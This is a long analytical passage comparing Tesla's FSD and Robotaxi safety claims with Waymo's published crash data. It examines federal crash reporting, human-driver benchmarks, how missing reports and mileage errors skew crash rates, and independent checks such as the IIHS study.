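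| Road type | Share of manual miles | Share of FSD miles | Major collisions per million miles, manual | Major collisions per million miles, FSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 46% | 63% | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Arterial | 10% | 11% | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Urban collector | 33% | 22% | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Local street | 11% | 4% | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Across all roads, manually driven Teslas had 0.51 major collisions per million miles and FSD had 0.20, which makes FSD look 2.5 times safer. If FSD had driven the same mix of roads as the manual drivers, its rate would have been 0.26 and it would look 1.9 times safer.

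FSD still had the lower crash rate on every type of road, and the tow-truck problem doesn't arise because Tesla used the same definition for both groups. Missing crash records also matter less in this comparison, because if Tesla misses the same fraction of crashes in both groups, the ratio between their rates doesn't change. But when FSD is compared with a national average based on police reports, every crash Tesla misses makes FSD look safer.

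### New cars against old ones

The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8, according to industry data that Reuters used. Carmakers in general have added automatic braking and blind-spot monitoring over that period, so any recent car should be safer than average. Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, likened Tesla's comparison to boasting that a jet is faster than a Second World War bomber. In his review of Tesla's safety page, he called it "marketing puffery, and not a serious safety analysis".

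Tesla's data shows how much a car's equipment and age can affect collision rates without FSD. Its early cars without active safety features had 1.18 major collisions per million miles of manual driving, 2.3 times the rate of manually driven Teslas with those features. The drivers and cars also differ in other ways, but the gap is almost as large as the unadjusted gap between FSD and manual driving.

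Tesla's reason for including older cars is that most people on the road drive them. Its European dashboard calls its own early cars the most representative comparison for that purpose. The choice makes sense for estimating what would happen if Teslas with FSD replaced the cars now in use, but it can't show how much of the benefit comes from FSD. Even the replacement estimate can be too high. Tesla says FSD could save more than 32,000 lives a year, but Reuters reported that this figure assumes Teslas would replace every vehicle in the country, including freight trucks and motorcycles.

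### Five seconds, and who was driving

If FSD drifts towards a barrier and the driver grabs the wheel, but the car swerves and hits something eight seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual on its safety page, even though it falls within the General Order's 30-second window.

In NHTSA's sample of accidental Autopilot disengagements, a five-second window could miss up to 12 crashes for every 43 it caught. As a rough guide, correcting for a gap that size would cut a multiple of 7.3 to about 5.7. The true effect must be smaller, because every crash in that sample followed a disengagement, whereas many FSD crashes happen with the system still on.

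Tesla's reason for using a five-second window is reasonable, since a longer window includes more crashes that drivers caused by themselves. But for its federal reports, the company already has to identify crashes that happen within 30 seconds of the system being in use, so it could publish both counts.

Drivers also choose when to use FSD. Reuters cited research showing that motorists often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic, which would leave the hardest miles to manual driving. A person also supervises every FSD mile, so the figures measure the software and an alert human together and can't show how the software would perform alone.

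In its dashboard for European regulators, Tesla acknowledges that it can't control for traffic, weather, time of day or driving difficulty across its fleet, and says readers should treat the results as "observational associations". But on its US safety page, Tesla calls the improvement "clear and undeniable".

Tesla's figures for customers in Europe avoid some of these problems. zecar, an electric-car site, reported that Tesla compares FSD there only with manually driven Teslas in the same countries, starting from the date each country approved the system. But the totals are still small enough for the results to change a lot. EVwire noted that FSD's advantage fell from 5.2-fold in the first 65 million km to 4.1-fold across all 102 million. If the manual crash rate held steady, the advantage in the last 37 million km was only about threefold.

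### What former employees told Reuters

Reuters also interviewed a former Tesla self-driving engineer and nine former data labellers, who marked up video from customers' cars to train the software. Seven of the labellers said they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them. They described clips of cars failing to pull over for emergency vehicles, driving into construction zones, speeding, and hitting animals without braking. Three said that one team, nicknamed the "trauma team", worked on near misses of pedestrians. The engineer, who had reviewed Tesla's crash data for years, dismissed the company's safety claims outright.

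Reuters did not see the videos described in these accounts. Tesla selects clips for labelling partly because something went wrong in them, so the accounts can't show how often FSD fails. They are better evidence that particular failures occurred, especially where several people described the same one. Five people mentioned teams working on FSD's trouble with school buses.

Former employees recalled a Tesla on FSD that failed to brake on a freeway off-ramp and hit a concrete wall. The footage didn't show whether anyone was hurt. If Tesla's staff could watch the crash, Tesla had notice of it, and its duty to report would depend on whether an air bag deployed or anyone was taken to hospital. Reuters did not claim that Tesla left this or any other crash unreported. But NHTSA could compare the labelling archive with Tesla's crash reports, and the archive may contain crashes that a search of air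 bag records would miss.

The labellers also described two large screens in Tesla's Utah office showing how far FSD drove between driver interventions. One labeller said the number went up and down "like the stock market", without consistent improvement. According to Tesla's European dashboard, drivers are disengaging the system less often. The screens and the dashboard may cover different periods or groups of cars, and the figures on the screens are not public.

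### The senators' letter

On 16 June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA's administrator about the findings, listing the mismatched crash types, the older comparison fleet, the five-second window and the gaps in telemetry. Markey's office published the letter, which relies almost entirely on Reuters and Koopman and so adds political weight but little new evidence. The senators also suggested that Tesla may have chosen the tow-away comparison intentionally. The Reuters findings don't show intent, although the better data was in the same federal source.

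The senators asked NHTSA five questions, with answers due by 6 July:

- whether it had independently evaluated Tesla's safety claims;
- whether it had asked Tesla for the data and method behind them, and what Tesla had replied;
- what it had concluded about the five-second window;
- what it had concluded about crashes that telemetry might miss;
- why it lets Tesla redact its crash reports.

They also wanted the General Order to require companies to report their mileage, fleet size, the method behind any public safety claim, and dangerous events that don't end in a crash.

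It is unclear whether NHTSA replied. When Reuters asked about Tesla's safety claims in May, the agency referred it to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising. The commission declined to comment and had brought no enforcement action against Tesla. On 2 July, as part of its investigation of FSD in poor visibility, NHTSA required Tesla to report monthly mileage for FSD and Autopilot separately, which covers some of the senators' second question. The request doesn't cover how Tesla calculates its published multiples.

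### The Robotaxi figures

Tesla's first safety claim for its driverless cars was looser. On its July 2026 earnings call, its head of AI said they had covered more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Tesla's federal reports list six driverless crashes for May and June alone. Most Robotaxi crashes have been slow scrapes, so the claim may be fair by some definition, but the federal data has no "notable" category to check it against.

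Tesla published its first Robotaxi safety report on 22 October. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a short Chinese news item labelled as AI-written, gives the main figures. By 18 October the fleet had driven 4.99 million km (3.1 million miles) with no injuries, air bag deployments, or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. Using police data, Tesla estimated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four air bag deployments over the same distance.

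This comparison is better than the one on the FSD page because it uses air bag deployments for both Tesla and human drivers. But the sample is small. A fleet with a true deployment rate three-quarters of the human one would still have a 5 percent chance of driving 3.1 million miles without a deployment. The injury result is stronger if the estimate of nine is sound and Tesla's own count of zero is correct.

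The federal file casts doubt on that zero. By the end of September, Motorhead counted one driverless Robotaxi crash that involved an injury and hospital treatment. This is probably the September crash in Dallas, in which a rider alleged an injury after the car hit a pothole. Tesla may have left it out because nobody had confirmed the injury, because it doesn't treat hitting a pothole as a collision, or because the rider complained after the report came out. Any of these reasons could be defensible. The General Order counts alleged injuries, so the two records would differ even if Tesla had been honest in both.

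Four other injury crashes in the federal file seem to fall outside the safety report's scope. Two involved Robotaxis with monitors aboard. The other two involved Cybercabs with test drivers, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The 3.1 million miles are about what the driverless fleet alone should have covered by then, so leaving those crashes out is reasonable. But readers would be wrong to take "no injuries" as describing the whole programme.

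According to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla now updates the report every week. The driverless fleet's best week up to then was 558,000 miles. Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles on 2 December. To reach that total without counting supervised driving, the fleet would have needed a weekly average of nearly twice its best week from mid-October.

### Can the totals be reconciled with the federal reports?

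The published FSD totals can't be reconciled with the federal file from public information. A rough attempt shows where the difficulty lies.

| Count | What it covers | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's safety page, February 2026 | FSD, US and Canada, about 4.4 billion miles; a restraint fired | 830 |
| Tesla's European dashboard | FSD on Hardware 4 cars, North America, January to October 2025; a restraint fired | 382 |
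| Federal file, Electrek's count | FSD and Autopilot, US, all of 2025; any reported crash | 1,043 |
| Federal file, from Motorhead's figures | FSD and Autopilot, US, January to September 2025; an air bag fired | About 350 |

The 830 collisions on Tesla's page seem to cover about a year. If all of them were among the 1,043 federal reports for 2025, only about 200 reports would be left for all Autopilot crashes and all FSD crashes in which no restraint deployed.

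The air bag count is further from Tesla's figure. Motorhead found 950 Tesla crashes with air bag deployments in the first nine months of 2026, and the year-over-year increase it reported implies about 350 in the same months of 2025. The 2025 count works out to roughly 39 a month for both systems combined, while Tesla's page lists about 69 major collisions a month under FSD alone.

Missing reports could account for some or all of the gap, but so could differences in how the two counts were made. Tesla's major collisions include those that fired only a pre-tensioner, which the General Order doesn't treat as an air bag deployment. They also include Canadian crashes and perhaps some on private property. The two periods don't match exactly, which matters more because FSD use was growing fast. Motorhead may also have left out reports with an "unknown" in a relevant field. Pre-tensioners could explain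 most of the gap if they often fire without the air bags, but Tesla doesn't publish how often that happens.

Outsiders could test for missing federal crash reports if Tesla published a monthly count of air bag crashes on US public roads in which FSD was active within five seconds of the crash. All of these crashes must be reported, because the federal rule covers any crash within 30 seconds of the system being active and always requires a report when an air bag deploys. If Tesla's count for a month were higher than the number of air bag crashes in NHTSA's data, that would prove reports were missing. A lower count would prove much less, because the federal data also includes Autopilot crashes and Tesla redacts the software version that would separate them.

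NHTSA could run the full test because it can see the redacted fields. It would need Tesla's list of the collisions counted on its safety page, with the date, place, vehicle number and General Order report number of each. Tesla must already have most of that list to have calculated the totals.

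## What Waymo discloses and who has checked it

Waymo publishes the kind of crash list that would let outsiders check Tesla's totals if Tesla published one too. For every crash behind its safety statistics, Waymo gives the General Order report number in a file on its Safety Impact Data Hub, so readers can find the same crash in NHTSA's data. Waymo also publishes its mileage, although NHTSA has declined to require it.

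By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million "rider-only" miles, with no human driver in the car. Phoenix accounted for 92.1 million, the San Francisco Bay Area for 82.4 million, Los Angeles for 67.1 million, Austin for 21.1 million and Atlanta for 8.6 million. A separate file divides most of these miles into map cells of about half a square mile.

The mileage is Waymo's own count, and outsiders have no independent record to check it against. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a paper on insurance pricing, took its exposure figures from Waymo's announcements for that reason. The total is at least plausible. Waymo added about 51 million miles between April and June, or about 185 miles a day for each of the roughly 3,000 cars mentioned in a reposted 2026 article from The Verge, which a busy taxi could manage.

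Trips with a test driver aboard also produce crash reports, but Waymo does not publish their mileage on the hub, so readers cannot use the hub to calculate a crash rate for those trips.

### Coverage, timeliness and content

Waymo clearly reports very minor crashes, though not necessarily all of them. It estimates that in 41 percent of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. On the hub, Waymo argues that it is "highly unlikely" to have missed any crash with an injury or an air bag deployment, because its sensors detect collisions, the federal rule is strict and NHTSA can investigate. Tesla could make much the same argument about its Robotaxis.

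No outside researcher appears to have checked Waymo's crash reports against police records or news coverage, so their completeness is nearly as untested as that of Tesla's. But there is no public evidence of gaps in Waymo's reports like those NHTSA has found or suspected in Tesla's, and NHTSA does not appear to have opened an inquiry into Waymo's crash reporting.

Outsiders can't fully check whether Waymo reports crashes on time, either. Its file gives the exact day of each crash, which NHTSA removes from its own version, but not the day Waymo learned of it. Waymo clearly records when it learns of crashes, because it once published those dates by mistake in place of the crash dates for three crashes.

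Waymo's narratives are much easier to read than Tesla's driver-assistance reports. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* contains a typical one. In September 2026, a Waymo was waiting at a red light in an Atlanta left-turn lane when a car moved into the lane and hit it from behind. A passenger in the Waymo alleged a moderate injury. The public version omits the day and street names. According to Waymo (2025), NHTSA redacts the addresses, and the company adds the date and location back in its own download.

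The narratives contain mistakes, such as a report on a June 2026 crash in which Waymo placed Scottsdale in California instead of Arizona. Waymo also writes the narratives itself, and even a readable one can leave things out. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify the narratives in all operators' federal ADS reports through August 2026, then compared the results with the other fields on the form. The narrative never mentioned the air bag deployment in at least 20 of the 112 crashes where the form recorded one, and never mentioned the injury in at least 18 of the 241 crashes with an injury.

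Jang also found 26 crashes in which the points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. Working from the narratives, the model identified only 7 of them. Jang attributes the misses to the model picking up the operators' framing. A human reader might do better, but anyone who uses the narratives to decide who hit whom should also check the contact fields.

Tesla's former practice of hiding every Robotaxi narrative was unusual among robotaxi companies. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), examined the narratives of 977 incidents that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and others reported from 2021 to 2024. Nearly all contained some redactions, and a few operators' reports hid the whole text. But only two narratives were too incomplete for the researchers to judge how serious the crash was.

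### Corrections and revised reports

Waymo's public log of changes to its data hub includes the company's own errors. In October 2024 Waymo thanked two readers, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, whose questions had led to some of that month's changes. Until then, Waymo had not counted a crash as an injury crash if the form listed the severity as "unknown", even when the narrative mentioned an injury. The new rule added four older crashes to the total. In January 2025 Waymo disclosed that one of its files had wrongly marked eight injury crashes as having no injury, although its published rates had used the right figures.

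These were errors in Waymo's analysis, but the company has also revised its reports to NHTSA. In August 2024 it filed a third version of a report that had originally listed no injuries, and the new version listed injuries of unspecified severity. The Machine Record's *A speeding car struck a Waymo vehicle in autonomous mode from behind* describes another revised report, on a May 2024 crash on a Los Angeles freeway. Waymo first gave the severity as "unknown" and changed it to "serious" after receiving an allegation of injury. The highway patrol had called the injuries mild to moderate.

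Tesla similarly revised its slip-lane report, from property damage to an injury with hospital treatment. Such revisions are normal under a rule that counts allegations and don't show that the first version was careless.

### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo compares its crashes with a human benchmark, an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It publishes the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, and the counts in this table are calculated from those two figures.

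| Outcome, through June 2026 | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Range allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Air bag deployment in any vehicle | About 80 | About 437 | 82% | 77–85% |

The last column is a 95 percent interval calculated from Waymo's counts. The calculation treats the human figure as exact, so the real uncertainty is greater. Waymo also reports 93 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86 percent fewer involving cyclists and 82 percent fewer involving motorcyclists. It did least well in front-to-rear crashes between vehicles, with 88 injury crashes against an expected 169.

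Waymo has too few miles to say anything firm about deaths alone, so it counts them with serious injuries.

The serious-injury row depends heavily on police reports. When a federal report lists a serious injury or a death, Waymo requests the police report and counts the crash only if the police gave it the same severity. If Waymo can't get the police report in time, it marks the outcome as unknown. This matches how police data classifies human drivers' crashes, but a missing report can only lower Waymo's count.

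The June 2026 Scottsdale crash may be an example. The Machine Record shows that an SUV hit a stationary Waymo from behind and an ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries. Yet Waymo's figures imply a total of three serious crashes by the end of June, including one in Phoenix, and both counts are the same as in the hub's March release. If the crash was left out, the police may have graded the injury as less severe, their report may not have arrived, or the car may have had a test driver aboard. Adding one crash would hardly change the conclusion, since 4 against 58 is still a 93 percent reduction.

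### How much depends on the benchmark

Waymo builds the human injury rate in several steps:

1. It takes police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and divides by the miles that people drive there.
2. It gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. These tend to be dense districts with more crashes. When Waymo introduced this step in 2024, it raised the human injury rate by 29 percent and the air bag rate by 18 percent.
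3. It increases the injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that, by NHTSA's estimate, nobody reports to the police.

Each adjustment has a good reason, but each makes Waymo look better. The published figures imply that the third raised the human rate from about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles to 3.77. Waymo's rate was 0.67, so without that adjustment the reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82. If the second still adds 29 percent, removing it too would leave a reduction of about 66 percent. Removing both is harsh on Waymo, because people do fail to report crashes and Waymo does drive in busy areas.

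The benchmark also changes between releases. In San Francisco, the human injury rate fell from 7.25 per million miles in the March release to 6.71 in the June release, probably because Waymo was driving in a different mix of neighbourhoods. Percentages from different releases are therefore not strictly comparable.

Waymo's crash rate leaves out some crashes that appear in federal reports: those in which nothing touched the Waymo car and those in which the car was legally parked. Police data would not list the car as a crashed vehicle in either case. If a Waymo braked abruptly and caused two other cars to collide, the crash would appear in NHTSA's file but not in Waymo's rate. Excluding such crashes is consistent with the human data, but it also leaves out a kind of harm that an automated car might cause more often than a person would.

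Waymo stopped comparing its total crashes, counting every severity, with those of human drivers after the June 2025 change to the General Order. No human crash data uses the order's new thresholds for minor crashes. The change did not affect Waymo's injury and air bag figures.

### Who has checked the results

Waymo's own researchers wrote the main papers behind the hub and published them in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. One compared 7.1 million miles of Waymo driving with human benchmarks and found 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes and 80 percent fewer injury crashes. The next covered 56.7 million miles and broke the results down by type of crash. Peer reviewers assess the method but don't audit the company's mileage or look for missing crashes.

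Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, and Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving with those of human drivers. Waymo had 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injury than drivers generally. Against drivers of newer cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. The comparison with newer cars avoids one of the main objections to Tesla's statistics, that they compare new cars with old ones.

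The claims study also comes closest to testing whether Waymo's crash reports are complete, because a person whose car a Waymo has hit can make a claim whether or not Waymo files a federal report. But Waymo took part in the study and supplied the mileage, and its driverless fleet has since driven more than ten times the distance studied.

The most useful outside check is the IIHS study. Teoh and his colleagues reduced the 977 incidents to 736 by removing those that were not crashes, happened off public roads or had a human driving. They then read each narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They judged that 159 crashes were or might be reportable, 64 of which involved a Waymo with no driver.

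Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower (95 percent interval, 60 to 75 percent). Its injury crash rate was 81 percent lower (68 to 89 percent). Waymo cars hit another vehicle from behind 91 percent less often than human drivers did.

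IIHS and Waymo used different methods to compare Waymo's injury crash rate with that of human drivers, and they got almost the same result. Waymo raises the human rate to include crashes that people don't report, and its benchmark is now 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. IIHS used a benchmark of 1.49 and left out the Waymo crashes that a person probably wouldn't have reported. The agreement between the two methods is better evidence than either result alone.

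IIHS and Waymo agree much less about San Francisco. IIHS found that Waymo's overall crash rate there was only 35 percent lower than human drivers', and its injury rate about 76 percent lower, while Waymo reports a 90 percent injury reduction on its hub. IIHS compared Waymo's city driving with a region that includes Oakland and its surroundings, where driving may be easier. It also noticed that the federal mileage estimate for the region had changed sharply in 2024, possibly because of an error. The true injury reduction could well lie between 76 and 90 percent. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 percent higher than the human one, but that result is based on two crashes.

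IIHS's check was only partly independent. It took Waymo's mileage from Waymo's paper and its crashes from Waymo's reports, and it assumed that no fatal crash had gone unreported because the press would have noticed. Study authors Teoh and Kidd had also written a checklist for this kind of study with Waymo researchers, and Waymo's hub quotes IIHS's chief research officer praising Waymo's openness. Such connections are common in a small field, and the study fully describes its method.

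Jang's study avoids the problem with Waymo's mileage by examining what kinds of crash automated cars have rather than how often they crash. When human drivers have rear-end crashes, there is one striking vehicle for each one struck. Among driverless cars in the more severe rear-end crashes, Jang found about one that hit another vehicle for every eight that were hit. That supports the IIHS finding on rear-end crashes, but the study still relies on the reports the companies filed, and it can't show that a fleet crashes less often.

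The results don't apply to other companies or to roads Waymo doesn't use. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have noted that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. IIHS points out that 31 of the 64 Waymos in its reportable crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people were at risk of injury. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is a fair measure of current road safety but not of how well a careful person drives.

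### Incidents that never reach the crash data

Waymo's good crash record doesn't cover traffic violations that don't cause a collision. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that Waymos in Atlanta and Austin had driven past stopped school buses with flashing lights and extended stop arms. Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished installing a software fix on 17 November 2025.

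Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes NHTSA's finding that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after that date. The public version of the filing does not show the total. Waymo said it had received no citations since March. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so the General Order did not require Waymo to report any of the incidents the filing covered.

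The Verge article gives another example, a Waymo that blocked an ambulance in Austin, and reports that safety advocates call the federal data incomplete because it rarely includes such incidents. Someone could die because an ambulance was delayed, even if no car was damaged. The same gap affects Tesla, whose Robotaxis face a petition over speeding in school zones. Neither company publishes a count of these events, so Waymo's crash disclosures don't show how often they happen.

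### What California and Texas collect

California requires more reporting than the federal government does. Since 2014, companies testing self-driving cars on its roads have had to report any crash that causes an injury or property damage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The state's motor vehicle department also collects mileage from these companies. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, collects data on trips in automated vehicles.

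Waymo files under all of these rules. It still produces the figures itself, but it sends them to agencies that can take away its permits, as California did with Cruise. A researcher could compare the figures with the roughly 150 million miles that Waymo's hub lists for Los Angeles and the Bay Area.

California gets far less data from Tesla than from Waymo. Tesla has a permit to test automated cars with a human driver, but its state filings through 2025 show no autonomous test miles after 2019 and only about 560 in all since 2016. Tesla's customers have driven far more miles than that in California with FSD on, but those miles don't count because FSD (Supervised) is driver assistance. For the same reason, the data on automated rides excludes Tesla's Bay Area ride service. The state's motor vehicle department proposed an overhaul of its rules in 2025, so the filing requirements may have changed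 since.

Texas had few requirements until 2026. Since late May, companies have needed state authorisation to run driverless cars commercially, and they must register the vehicles. The official fleet counts for Tesla and Waymo come from this register, which records how many cars a company may use but not how far they drive or how often they crash.

Texas therefore gets much the same information about both companies, and any further detail depends on what each chooses to publish. Both run driverless cars in Austin. Waymo reports on its hub 21.1 million miles there through June 2026 and a rate that implies about 11 injury crashes. Tesla combines Austin with its other cities in its Robotaxi totals.

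## How missing reports change a comparison of Tesla and Waymo

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage every quarter, and Tesla has published its own every week since October 2026, so anyone can compare the companies' reported crashes per mile. Nobody knows how many crashes Tesla has failed to report, but it is easy to calculate how much a given number of missing reports would change the comparison.

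### The formula

A company's reported crash rate is its true rate multiplied by its coverage, the share of reportable crashes that it files. A fleet that has 10 crashes per million miles and files 80 percent of them has a reported rate of 8. Applying this to both companies gives:

true Tesla-to-Waymo ratio = reported ratio × (Waymo's coverage ÷ Tesla's coverage)

The table assumes that Waymo reports everything. A ratio above 1 means that Tesla crashes more often.

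| Tesla's coverage | True ratio if Tesla's reported rate is half of Waymo's | True ratio if it is four times Waymo's |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 4 |
| 80% | 0.63 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 8 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 10 |

If Tesla's reported crash rate is higher than Waymo's, counting Tesla's missing crashes would only widen the gap. A fourfold gap would close only if the share of crashes Waymo reports were a quarter of the share Tesla reports. If Tesla's reported rate is half of Waymo's and Waymo reports every crash, Tesla's true rate is higher when it reports fewer than half of its crashes. If Waymo reports only 80 percent, that threshold drops to 40 percent. In general, the threshold is the ratio of Tesla's reported rate to Waymo's, multiplied by the share of crashes Waymo reports. Doubts about Tesla's reporting therefore weaken claims that its cars are safer than Waymo's much more than claims that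 they are less safe.

Counting too many miles lowers a crash rate just as missing reports do. If half of Tesla's published miles come from a service whose crashes belong in another file, the reported rate is half what it should be. Even correct mileage doesn't make two fleets comparable. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that a system in more complex surroundings has more opportunities to crash.

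### Fourteen crashes in 800,000 miles

The best-known estimate of the Robotaxi crash rate dates from February 2026, when Tesla had reported 14 crashes. Tesla's fourth-quarter results showed roughly 700,000 paid miles through November, which Electrek extrapolated to about 800,000 by mid-January. Dividing that by the 14 crashes gave one crash every 57,000 miles. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* acknowledges that Tesla never confirmed the 800,000 figure.

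Fourteen crashes is a small count, so chance affects the estimated crash rate. If crashes happen independently at a steady rate, the count over a fixed distance follows a Poisson distribution, and a count of 14 gives a 95 percent interval of 7.7 to 23.5 for the long-run average. Over 800,000 miles, that is one crash every 34,000 to 105,000 miles.

The interval allows for chance but not for errors in the mileage, which may be just as large. Earlier estimates had used other totals:

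- In autumn 2025 TechSpot, a technology news site, divided 250,000 miles by four crashes and got one per 62,500. Tesla had given investors that mileage for the Austin fleet.
- A later TechSpot article used nine crashes and roughly 500,000 miles through November, or one per 55,000.
- With the 700,000 miles that Electrek later used for the same month, those nine crashes would come to one per 78,000.

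The 700,000 miles probably include driving in the San Francisco Bay Area, whose crashes are not among the 14. Tesla gave a figure of 250,000 miles on its October earnings call, so the Austin cars alone would have had to drive another 450,000 miles in less than six weeks. Even with the 42 active cars that Electrek counted the following February, that is about 275 miles per car per day, well above the roughly 185 that Waymo's cars average. Electrek itself counts the Bay Area in Tesla's paid mileage.

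By mid-January, the Austin fleet would have covered about 420,000 miles if it continued at its early pace after October, or about 600,000 if it doubled that pace. Fourteen crashes would then mean one every 30,000 to 43,000 miles. An error in the other direction overstates the crash rate, because paid miles leave out trips without a customer, while crashes on those trips still count. Public data are not enough to make either correction precisely.

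The same problem affects later totals. *Tesla Robotaxi passes 2.4 million paid miles* (Juurikas, 2026) reports the cumulative figure through June 2026 and lists the Bay Area among the live markets. In late July, Tesla claimed only 380,000 miles without monitors, so less than a sixth of that distance was driverless.

### Which human drivers?

News coverage compared the 14 crashes with several different human rates:

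| Human rate | Expected crashes in 800,000 miles | Robotaxi multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's estimate for minor collisions, one per 229,000 miles | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Police-reported crashes, one per 500,000 miles | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| The same, adjusted for unreported crashes, one per 200,000 miles | 4.0 | 3.5 |

EVXL describes the 229,000 miles as the figure for Tesla drivers, but according to Electrek it is Tesla's estimate for the average American driver.

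None of these human crash rates covers the same kind of crash as the 14 reports. Tesla counts a minor collision only if the car's speed changes by at least 5 mph in an instant, and most of the 14 Robotaxi crashes were well below that threshold.

Judging by the speeds and narratives, at most six of the crashes could have reached Tesla's threshold: the fence, the metal chain, the car that reversed into a Robotaxi, the two SUVs that each hit a Robotaxi from behind, and the bus. Six crashes would be 1.7 times the expected 3.5, a difference that chance alone could explain. If the Robotaxis drove only 420,000 to 600,000 miles, the multiple would be between 2.3 and 3.3. The widely repeated "four times worse" therefore overstates what the 14 crashes show, but it is also probably based on too many miles.

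The comparison with police-reported crashes needs a similar correction. IIHS judged that only 22 percent of the automated-vehicle crashes it examined from 2021 to 2024 were serious enough for a reasonable person to report. The same share of Tesla's 14 crashes would be three. Human drivers in the cities IIHS studied had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, which is also about three in 800,000 miles. Tesla's true share is probably higher, because the 2025 General Order already exempts many trivial crashes. If seven of the 14 were police-reportable, the Robotaxis would have had about twice the human rate.

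### Human crashes that nobody reports

Human drivers also fail to report crashes. IIHS estimates that around half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries go unreported. Drivers don't report partly to keep their insurance premiums down, while a robotaxi company risks penalties for not reporting. Robotaxis also carry expensive sensors, so a light bump is more likely to exceed a damage threshold for reporting.

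The coverage formula also applies to human drivers. If a robotaxi company reports every crash and people report half of theirs, a fleet with exactly the human crash rate will appear to crash twice as often as people do. The adjusted rate in the table, one crash per 200,000 miles, implies that police hear of 40 percent of crashes. Using the IIHS estimate that they hear of half would give one crash per 250,000 miles.

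Adjusting the human crash rate for unreported crashes helps Tesla and Waymo equally when each is compared with human drivers. The adjustment cancels out when the companies are compared with each other, provided that both use the same human rate. Comparing Tesla's multiple from one article with Waymo's percentage from another can mislead, because Waymo adjusts its injury benchmark for unreported crashes and most press estimates for Tesla don't.

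The average driver may also be the wrong comparison. DSHR's Blog (2026) argues that because Tesla is running a taxi service, its cars should be judged against taxi drivers. That makes sense for a passenger choosing between two rides, and taxi drivers' streets and hours would also be closer to those of Tesla's cars. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Chen and Shladover (2024) compared Uber drivers in San Francisco with supervised automated cars and with driverless Waymo and Cruise vehicles, but nobody seems to have made a similar comparison for Tesla in Austin.

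### The driverless miles

The figures for cars without a monitor are more reliable, because Tesla states the driverless mileage separately. Motorhead counted 24 driverless crashes over nearly 2 million miles through September 2026, or one every 83,000 miles, with a 95 percent interval of 56,000 to 130,000.

The average hides a large change. Estimating the mileage at each month's end from the totals that Tesla gave in July and September produces roughly the following:

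| Period | Driverless crashes | Approximate miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to July 2026 | 9 | 475,000 | 50,000 |
| August | 9 | 450,000 | 50,000 |
| September | 6 | 1 million | 170,000 |

The number of Robotaxi crashes rose in August, but so did the mileage, and in September the crash rate fell by about two-thirds. Motorhead wrote that crashes "surged" in both months and had risen faster than miles. The Cybercab's arrival in September may have changed the rate, since the Cybercab is a different car and presumably began on easy routes.

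The September figure could still be too low because of late reports. At the earlier rate, a million miles would have produced about 20 crashes. For missing reports to explain the whole improvement, Tesla would need to have filed only 30 percent of its September crashes by mid-October. That seems unlikely, even given Tesla's history of late filing, but a smaller shortfall would explain part of the improvement. Tesla might also have started including miles that it had previously left out, such as empty Cybercab test runs. Later releases will show whether Tesla reported more September crashes, but not whether it changed how it counts miles.

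A single month is weak evidence in either direction. When only one new Robotaxi crash appeared in March 2026, Electrek warned that the number meant nothing without the month's mileage and noted that an ice storm had closed the service for several days in January.

### Tesla and Waymo in Austin

Austin is a good place to compare Tesla and Waymo because both run cars there. In February, Electrek counted 51 Waymo reports from the city in the federal crash data.

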